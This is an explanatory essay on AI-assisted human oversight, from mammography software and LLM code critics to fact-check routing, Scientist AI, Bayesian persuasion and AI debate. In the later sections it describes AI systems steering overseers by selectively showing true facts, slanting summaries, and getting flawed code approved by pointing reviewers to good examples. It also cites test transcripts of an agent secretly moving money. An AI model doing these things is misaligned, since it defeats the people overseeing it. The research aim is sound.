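Procedure clearly matters, as the systems view holds. The Warwick participants missed noticeably fewer tumours when the same boxes appeared later. But that improvement, like the one from strong warnings, was on images with a box in the wrong place. Having people answer before seeing the AI's verdict and rewarding them for accuracy make them slower to accept that verdict, but do nothing to make a radiologist look at a tumour that neither she nor the software has noticed. Showing marks on request seems most likely to protect her search for such tumours, though only in places she hasn't clicked on, and the evidence comes from untrained people.

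A first answer offers more protection if the reader can't take it back. In the invented example of 100 cancers, the reader missed six unmarked cancers that she would have caught without the software. Suppose she had found four of them in her first search but dropped them when no mark appeared, and had never noticed the other two because she expected the software to help. If she weren't allowed to withdraw recalls made before seeing the marks, she would have caught those four but still missed the other two.

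The formula in the 2010 experiment also keeps the reader's opinion independent, because she never sees the software's output. It worked better than marks on request for the four radiologists, although the difference was not significant across all nine readers. But the formula improved the average by relying on missing marks, much as readers do. It gave any unmarked finding a software score of zero, which lowered the combined score of every tumour the software had missed.

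Making every first recall stand would preserve many false alarms. In the Stockholm experiment, the rule would have kept 57 correct suspicions of cancer that readers dropped when they had the AI, along with 111 false ones. But half of the women in that experiment had cancer. If one woman in 200 had cancer, the same rates of change would mean almost 390 false suspicions for each correct one, though radiologists in a clinic suspect far fewer healthy women to begin with. A colleague who hasn't seen the software's output could review the disputed cases, but that would take some of the time the software was supposed to save.

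## Does pointing help people check language models?

Companies that build language models pay people to check what the models write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. If the raters miss a mistake, the training rewards it. Companies also rely on human checks when testing a model before release and monitoring it in use.

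Checking language models gets harder as they improve, because a rater may have to judge a long program or a record of everything an AI agent did. Researchers therefore give raters AI assistants, an approach called scalable or amplified oversight. Unlike the older software for marking mammograms, these assistants are often more accurate than the people they help. A rater can raise her average accuracy just by copying the assistant, but that would make her useless as a check on it.

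### Critics that comment on code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early assistant of this kind. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model based on GPT-4 to review code that ChatGPT had written. This critic quoted a piece of the code and attached a comment explaining what was wrong with it. The quotation shows the reader where to look, as a mark on a mammogram does, but the comment also states a conclusion.

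The researchers needed to know where the mistakes were, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed code without help, typically taking about 50 minutes per example. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred the critic's review to a human one 63 percent of the time.

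The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments and edited them caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own, so they mostly filtered what the critic had flagged. The totals don't show whether the contractors became worse at finding bugs the critic had missed, the kind of effect that the experiments on unmarked cancers measured.

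Researchers have since worked on automating more of the review. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads the same material several times, and a flaw counts as found if any reading flags it. In related work on problem-solving, the share of problems solved at least once rises steeply with more attempts, then levels off. If searching for flaws follows the same curve, repeated readings will still miss some flaws, and finding those will take a different model or a person.

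### Sending people the uncertain cases

People don't have to check everything. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the fact-checking study mentioned earlier, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind used people only for cases they were likely to judge better than the AI.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from a Google chatbot's answers to real users. Specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI checker broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

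The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. People recruited online judged 75.1 percent correctly individually, and 80.6 percent when several voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the human vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore sent those 280 sentences to people and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

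The gain from this kind of routing is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage over the AI on those cases. Here that is 14.6 percent of 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. Routing works only if the AI's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong and people don't find the same cases equally hard. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

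Routing also avoids a common problem with combining people and AI. Jain and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, as finding that the combination often does worse than one of the two would alone. It is more likely to beat both when the people are better at the task than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. When the AI is better on average, the first condition isn't met, but routing picks out a group of cases where people still do better.

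However, routing doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people. Nobody would have checked the other 125 or so, which were just over half of the mistakes.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested what people should see when they check the uncertain sentences. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group worked without help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, from search results alone to everything the checker produced. One of these nine groups saw the AI argue for both verdicts. The table shows three of the ten groups.

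| Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent figure is calculated from the other two in its row. It means that raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts corrected far fewer of its mistakes than unassisted raters did, and the researchers' statistical test confirms the drop. Raters who saw only the evidence did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence was the only one of the nine forms of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy.

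This is the best result for pointing in any of the experiments on language models, but the overall improvement is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, and with nine forms of assistance tested, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one would do that well by luck, even if none of them helped. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other forms.

Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong when its verdict was wrong, but a wrong verdict can follow from good evidence. The AI might have found the right web page and misread it, and a rater who sees only the quotation, without the mistaken verdict, then has what she needs to answer correctly. When software leaves a tumour unmarked, however, the pointing itself has failed. The equivalent in fact-checking would be a search that missed the page that settles the question, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not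 separate those cases from the others. In the experiment's favour, the quotations came from a run of the AI that had ended in the wrong verdict, so they could easily have been slanted towards it, but they still didn't mislead raters on average.

The experiment also doesn't show that a verdict alone is harmful. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only its verdict did somewhat worse than unassisted raters, but the difference wasn't significant. They did clearly worse when the verdict came with a confidence level, or with the evidence and reasoning behind it. An argument with citations gives raters a reason to believe the verdict that they don't get from the verdict alone. This counts against the idea that showing more of the AI's work helps people catch its errors.

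Verdicts can still be the better choice where the AI is usually right. When raters saw reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose about 15 points where the AI was right and fell about 16 where it was wrong, so this help improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time. Average accuracy rose slightly because the AI was right on about 60.5 percent of the uncertain sentences. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller forms of help did better than evidence alone. A company that only wants accurate ratings might therefore show verdicts on easy cases and evidence on hard ones. But showing verdicts on easy cases would make it harder for people to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

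Paying people for accuracy didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to a rater's hourly pay for anyone who got at least 80 percent right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters.

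### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence helps people check an AI's answer only if they read it. In an earlier experiment on question answering, participants opened the sources behind an AI's answer only 22 to 28 percent of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made evidence easier to reach by putting two passages one click away in the same window. Its 208 online participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict on it and the AI's level of certainty. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

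Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they also had an explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence. People who trust an AI too much may therefore be the least likely to look at the evidence that would correct them.

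*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that the explanations did not increase over-reliance. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding of harm from reasoning and verdicts. But all of Warren's participants saw a verdict and a certainty level, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding an explanation. Participants could also reject a verdict by asking for more research, without working out the right answer themselves.

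In their trial sessions, Warren and colleagues at first asked people to judge whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make them engage with the AI. There were only three sessions, but they suggest that people who have the evidence and enough time may have little use for a verdict.

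### The effect of practice

To get enough ratings of each sentence for a vote, Jain and colleagues opened the evidence-only condition to everyone who had taken part so far. The majority vote was now correct on 84.5 percent of the 280 uncertain sentences. With the AI's verdicts on the other sentences included, overall accuracy was 91.3 percent, significantly better than the 89.3 percent achieved when people judged the same 280 sentences without help.

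However, the ratings without help came from the first round, and many of the raters who now had the evidence had practised since then. The researchers later ran another round with the same pool of raters, this time including new groups with and without help.

| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| People without help, first round | 89.3% |
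| People with evidence, later round open to earlier participants | 91.3% |
| People without help, final round | 90.3% |
| People with evidence, final round | 90.5% |

In the final round, evidence made almost no difference, so much of the earlier two-point gain may have come from practice. Each sentence also had fewer ratings in that round, which makes a majority vote less accurate and could explain why neither group's figure reached 91.3 percent. But this applied equally to both groups, so it can't explain why evidence stopped helping.

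Individual raters without help had improved from 67.3 to 74.1 percent accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Those who saw the AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence level, were right only 70.0 percent of the time, which is significantly less. One would expect this as people get better at a task, because they need the AI's help less when it is right and have more correct judgments that it could talk them out of when it is wrong.

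The final round suggests that the best form of assistance depends on who is checking. A company could find that verdicts help its new raters, keep using the verdicts, and not notice when they start to do harm. Evidence was safer because it did not significantly reduce accuracy in any round.

### Two answers, or one task in pieces

Evidence-only assistance suits fact-checking because a quotation can often settle the question. Jain later directed a study of a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which Xu, Dahmani and colleagues published in May 2026. They collected 1,886 questions on subjects such as graduate-level science, long stories and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. On the main test set, the AI model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 49.9 percent of the time.

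Routing by confidence raised accuracy only slightly here, to 69.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. Its confidence was least useful for detecting deception. When a correct judgment on the deception tasks was compared with a wrong one, the AI's confidence was higher for the correct one only about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers got the same result with 39 different ways of calculating confidence.

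Confidence that is consistently too high is easier to correct, since researchers can measure how often the AI is right at each confidence level and rescale the levels to match. Rescaling can't help if right and wrong answers have the same confidence. A company then can't use the AI's confidence to choose which transcripts its people should read.

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people answer the questions on which the AI was least confident. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7 percent. Majority-vote accuracy rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.5 percent.

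Most of the individual gain was on questions the AI had answered correctly. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 percent without help to 24.6 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, because participants adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61 percent of the time when its main answer was wrong. But these participants did no worse with help than without it, so this isn't over-reliance in the sense used here. Their accuracy on these questions was also so low without help that it had little room to fall.

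The other method split a question into smaller parts. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined everything into a final answer. This worked fairly well on 20 questions that required looking up several separate facts, raising the majority vote's accuracy from 45 to 55 percent, while the AI alone got 30 percent. The improvement on long stories was larger, but people contributed almost nothing to it because the AI answered nearly all the parts itself, and the final accuracy was the same as the AI's.

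The test included only 17 deception transcripts, but splitting the task got all of them wrong. The AI alone judged 14 correctly, and people without help judged nine correctly. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The method turned this into ten questions on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the method produced 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

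Choosing the questions is a form of pointing because it determines which parts of the problem people consider. The suspicious behaviour in these transcripts was like a tumour left unmarked on a scan. Participants had even less chance of finding it than a radiologist has of finding the tumour, because the radiologist still decides whether to recall the patient, while the participants only answered questions for the AI to combine.

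Xu and colleagues suggest instead showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted, which would be much closer to the marks on a mammogram. This would avoid losing the main question, but people might pay less attention to the passages that aren't highlighted. The researchers haven't tested this approach.

### More help, fewer corrections

Jain also led the largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

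People working without help were right on 62.5 percent of the items and the AI model Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent, but they often made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0 percent.

The researchers then tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which one Sonnet favoured or how confident it was. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in answers wherever it was confident. Raters could edit those answers and completed the remaining parts themselves.

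| Type of help | Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Pre-filled subtasks from Gemini | Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Correction rate | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the correction rate fell by more than a third in both cases, much as in the invented example of 100 cancers. With the candidate answers, people got about 190 more items right among those Sonnet answered correctly, and about 220 fewer among those it answered wrongly. The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7 to about 7 percent. As a result, a perfect method of choosing between the person's answer and Sonnet's would be about 72 percent accurate, down from 78.

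On the robot tasks, the lost corrections meant that raters let more unsafe plans through. Raters without help correctly judged 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 percent when they had candidate answers and 84.9 percent when they had pre-filled subtasks. With either kind of help, they were more accurate on the safe plans.

These are observational comparisons, so they don't prove that the assistance caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. For the robot tasks, the group without help had only 11 people, so a few careful raters could have changed its results substantially. The researchers also counted the AI as right or wrong based on the answer it gave when working alone, which was not always what the raters saw.

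But a difference in ability between the groups would not easily explain the results. Less able raters should have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong. Instead, raters with help did better when the AI was right, by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 with the subtasks, and worse when it was wrong. The re-analysis of the British mammography trial found the same kind of split between marked and unmarked features, although the changes were much smaller.

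Neither form of assistance is pure pointing. The candidate answers came with arguments for them. The subtasks could have been closer to pointing if their answers had been left open, but most were already filled in. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96 percent of the parts, and in 86.5 percent of sessions the rater had nothing left to answer, so raters were mainly reviewing finished answers.

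Offering alternatives also did little to help people reject a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. Among raters who chose from the list, only 11 percent picked the right answer in the task about deceptive messages, and 16 percent in the task about users' preferences. Picking at random from three answers would have done better. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, but Shi and colleagues randomized the order and hid the ranking. Sonnet's rationale for its preferred answer may have been more persuasive, or people may have been drawn to the same wrong answers.

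One item shows how an accurate observation can mislead raters. A user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to choose between two similar replies. One ended with a question about whether the effects resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user had preferred this reply, and all three raters without help chose it too. The raters with help read in Gemini's subtasks that the user's question didn't mention a movie, that the reference was irrelevant and that the other reply was better. All three chose the other reply. The observation was accurate, but the user had presumably mentioned a movie earlier in the conversation, which neither group could see.

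Shi and colleagues tried a routing rule that kept the AI's answer unless the rater was more confident than the AI, but it did not recover the lost corrections. On items the AI got wrong, the final answers were still 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen the candidate answers than when they had worked without help. With subtasks instead of candidate answers, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help, even the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person and the AI.

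A second AI model was not a good substitute for people working alone. Gemini was slightly more accurate overall, but people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes on seven of the eight datasets. In every dataset, they also got some items right that both models got wrong. Three human raters probably cost more than another model, but they were less likely to repeat Sonnet's mistakes, at least until they saw its answers.

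## Can a capable system steer people by choosing what to show?

Mammography software misses some cancers because they are hard to detect, and nobody gains from the misses. Suppose the software marks 80 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone would also find 80. If its misses are unrelated to hers, it marks 16 of the 20 cancers she would overlook. Suppose instead that a program could predict which 20 she would overlook and left those 20 unmarked. It would still mark 80 percent of cancers when tested alone, but it would not help her find any of the ones she would overlook.

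There is no sign that any mammography product does this. But an AI system that knows much more than its user, and whose training favours some outcomes over others, could steer her in a similar way without saying anything false.

### Tools, agents and predictors

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting "tool AI", which informs users instead of acting for them. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. An agent works out which action would best achieve its goal and then carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation but only reports the result, with the likely consequences and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to accept, change or ignore. Karnofsky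 saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, because it isn't trying to maximise anything through what it displays.

Tool AI does more than point. Google Maps, for example, recommends a route, which is a conclusion. In Karnofsky's distinction, a tool can choose an action, but an agent also carries it out. Choosing an action and carrying it out are the last two of the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described.

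Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in the discussion under Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer, but he thought the mathematics of a tool was not much easier to get right than that of an agent, even if a tool "sounds safer" in English. Calling a system a tool doesn't determine what it optimises. If a company trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly, the training rewards the model for its effect on people, even though the model only displays text.

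Others in the discussion doubted that the person would remain much of a safeguard. One pointed out that someone who follows a large, complicated plan without understanding it could carry out a harmful scheme for the AI. A system administrator said that he routinely writes programs to answer questions, then lets the programs act on their own once their answers prove reliable. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an AI built only to answer questions might manipulate its users into asking easy questions.

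Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since developed a more detailed proposal with colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it. Scientists would use it for research, and developers would use it to block dangerous actions by other AI systems and to help build more advanced AI safely.

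*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of such a predictor. Its central component takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The training data separate established facts from records of people's claims, so the predictor should learn to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards a prediction for its consequences. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's organisation LawZero, illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. A predictor trained on how its own forecasts turned out could similarly learn to make them come true.

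Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with the same training error, and *C* is how much training could multiply that share. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training doesn't reward the predictor for the consequences of its predictions. They have not measured either quantity, and they have not yet specified an algorithm for sorting the training data. Their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

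Scientist AI is meant to remove the system's reason to steer people, whatever form its output takes. It isn't restricted to pointing, because the probabilities it gives are conclusions. If the design works, its verdicts could be safer than true facts selected by a system with its own aims.

Even this design withholds some information. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, but a safety check estimates a 30 percent risk that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system gives no prediction. The user might take the refusal as a sign that the steps are promising, since a very low figure would probably have been safe to release. The safety check might not account for this, because it compares the risk of answering with the risk of refusing.

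*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the answer to a question such as how to cure cancer could include building a dangerous agent. It also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting in the world. That is less of a problem if its data include experiments that people have run, as Bengio and his co-authors intend. The commercial objection, that the predictor would arrive too late to matter, may be harder to answer. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he believed the predictor could become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that the organisation is now working on agents, so this proposal is also moving from informing towards acting.

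### A prosecutor who never lies

Economists have worked out how far someone can steer a rational person while telling the truth. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

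His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50 percent and convicts. The other 40 defendants are all innocent, and she acquits them.

| 100 defendants, 30 guilty | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
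|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Investigation that reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdicts are no more accurate than they would have been without it, but all her mistakes now favour the prosecutor.

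The prosecutor's influence is limited because a rational judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her initial 30 percent, weighted by how often she reaches each one. If she convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least *t*, the share of defendants she convicts can't exceed 0.3/*t*. That limit is 60 percent at a threshold of 50 percent, and 33 percent at a threshold of 90 percent. A high standard of proof therefore protects innocent defendants even when the prosecutor controls the evidence.

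Mammography software also errs towards false marks, but its designers chose this for the patient's benefit. Someone who sees only one result at a time can't tell whether the selection was made for that reason or for the prosecutor's.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a sender can achieve with some investigation, he can also achieve with one that just recommends an action, which the receiver then follows. The prosecutor could replace his test results with the words "convict" and "acquit", and the judge would make the same decisions. For a rational person who knows how the system works, then, pointing to evidence offers no more protection than a recommendation that appears in exactly the same cases. The prosecutor in the model can design any investigation he likes, but in practice a requirement to quote real documents could still restrict a system, because a suitable passage may not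 exist.

### How well the model fits an AI system

The prosecutor has to commit to an investigation before he knows the result, and he can't hide the result afterwards. An AI system might roughly meet these conditions if its developers set its behaviour before release and test it. But the judge also knows exactly how the investigation works, whereas few users know how an AI selects what to show them.

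That ignorance can make people easier to steer. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their model gives the upper limit on what a sender can gain from a rational receiver in any communication game, but this limit doesn't apply to someone who misunderstands the evidence. If an investigation incriminated all 100 defendants regardless of guilt, a judge who knew this would learn nothing from it and convict nobody, while one who mistook it for a reliable test might convict them all.

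The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's threshold. Robertson adapts the example to a judge who is particularly averse to convicting the innocent, and shows how much depends on knowing exactly how averse she is. If she must be 51 percent sure to convict, rather than 50, the investigation in the table produces no convictions. The prosecutor can leave a margin for error, but if the investigation is designed to make the judge 60 percent sure, she will convict at most half of the defendants. An AI with records of thousands of a person's decisions could estimate that person's threshold much better than a prosecutor who has met them a few times.

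In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a sender can sometimes replace the official report with a message of his choice, and the receiver can't tell when he has. Suppose the prosecutor can do this in half of all cases. Even if the real investigation never incriminates an innocent person, he can make 35 of the 70 innocent defendants look guilty. Incriminating reports then cover more innocent defendants (35) than guilty ones (30), so the judge acquits everyone. Someone who distrusts an AI can likewise protect herself by ignoring it, but then she also loses its help.

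The model also assumes that the judge has thought of every possibility. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies people who haven't. A sender can disclose further data that disprove someone's mistaken idea of what causes what but leave her with a different mistaken idea. This works only if the real causes allow it and she is unaware of some of them. A system has more opportunities to do this if it can identify more possible causes than its user can.

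### Language models and true facts

Experiments show that language models given a goal present facts selectively. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 versions of language models on 160 invented situations, such as a bank describing a product to a customer. Each situation included three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model summarised each situation twice, once with neutral instructions and once for an institution that wanted, for example, more customers.

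The goal rarely changed which facts the models included. Even the most affected model left out only about one extra unfavourable fact, relative to favourable ones, in every 11 summaries. But the models tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe them more favourably, for instance by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900". The order shifted in favour of the goal by about 6 percent of the pairs of favourable and unfavourable facts for GPT-5.4, and by 17 percent for a version of DeepSeek v4.

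Restricting these models to exact quotations would have prevented the slanted wording, but not the slanted order. The experiment was also an easy test of selection, because a summary has room for six facts, while an AI that searches thousands of documents has to leave nearly everything out. Giannouris and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's decision.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment that did measure the effect on people. Researchers restricted a model to true claims and had it argue for a conspiracy theory. In 14.8 percent of conversations it failed to do so, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it was 64 percent as persuasive as the same model without the restriction. It could still emphasise suggestive facts,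 leave out context and place true statements side by side in misleading ways.

Requiring the model to tell the truth therefore weakened its persuasion by about a third and prevented some of it entirely, but much of it remained. The model was openly arguing for a conclusion, so the result doesn't show how well it could have persuaded people with quotations alone.

### Checking, and hearing the other side

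The prosecutor's power depends on the judge having no other source of evidence. Suppose the judge can order a perfect test of her own, and avoiding the trouble of ordering it matters a tenth as much to her as a correct verdict. If she convicted on the prosecutor's incriminating result alone, she would have an even chance of convicting an innocent person, so the test is well worth the trouble. She orders it in all 60 cases with an incriminating result and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

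The prosecutor can do slightly better by changing his investigation so that an incriminating result makes her 90 percent sure of guilt. The test is then worth no more to her than it costs, so she convicts without it. He gets only about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and she convicts about three innocent people instead of 30. The option to test protects innocent people even if she never uses it. If the test cost her more than half the value of a correct verdict, it would protect nobody.

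A rival can also supply the missing evidence. If a defence lawyer can investigate as freely as the prosecutor, each has a reason to reveal whatever the other leaves out. This works less well if both sides tend to miss the same things or both benefit from hiding something.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues applied this idea to AI in 2018. In "debate", two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The researchers assign the AI the wrong answer half the time.

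*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues found judges less accurate with such an adviser than with a debate. In earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. The AI systems in Khan's experiments could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found that debate was not consistently better than letting judges answer alone when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

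More recent experiments with people also favour debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments on both sides. Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant change. Among those who had a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not statistically significant.

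But the debate group started nearly ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the other group's, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so that difference could be due to chance. After reading a debate, people were still wrong more than four times in ten. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which was not a significant improvement.

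These comparisons also put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because researchers force it to be wrong half the time. An adviser that is usually right would raise average accuracy much more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by not forcing the adviser to defend false answers. However, testing an adviser that argues equally well for false answers is relevant to someone worried about an AI with aims of its own.

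Debate doesn't remove the problem of a large gap in ability. The same paper describes earlier research on four oversight games. Of the four, debate worked best at a given gap, but oversight succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system became stronger. A short exchange may also not be enough, since seeing the AI argue for both verdicts did not significantly improve raters' accuracy in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

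### When people can't judge what they are shown

Searching and debate help only if the person can evaluate what turns up. People can usually evaluate a quoted sentence or a marked spot on a mammogram. A step in a long proof can be harder to evaluate because it may depend on definitions and results from many pages earlier. Similarly, a security flaw in a large program may come from two functions in different files, each of which looks harmless alone.

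This difference between what an AI can show and what a person can check is the verification gap. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* divides the risk into two parts: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person does the check wrong. If each rate is 10 percent, a false claim gets through at most 20 percent of the time. Three independent checks would reduce that to at most 0.8 percent. But if the person doesn't understand the material and gets half of the checks wrong, the limit for one check is 60 percent. Repeating the check may hardly help, because the person is likely to make the same mistake again.

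People who can't evaluate a highlighted line of code still have to decide what to do about it. If they treat it as suspicious because the AI highlighted it, they are relying on the AI's conclusion. They also have less to question than if the AI had stated its conclusion and given a reason.

Pointing is more useful for finding mistakes than for ruling them out. One invalid step is enough to show that a proof fails, provided the reader can recognise it. But if she is shown 50 valid steps of a 1,000-step proof, she learns little about the other 950. An AI could therefore get flawed code approved by directing a reviewer to real examples of careful tests and well-written functions.

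A debating opponent could point out the flaw only if it can find it. Researchers use the term "obfuscated arguments" for long arguments that contain a mistake neither side can locate. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work on debate rules meant to reduce this problem.

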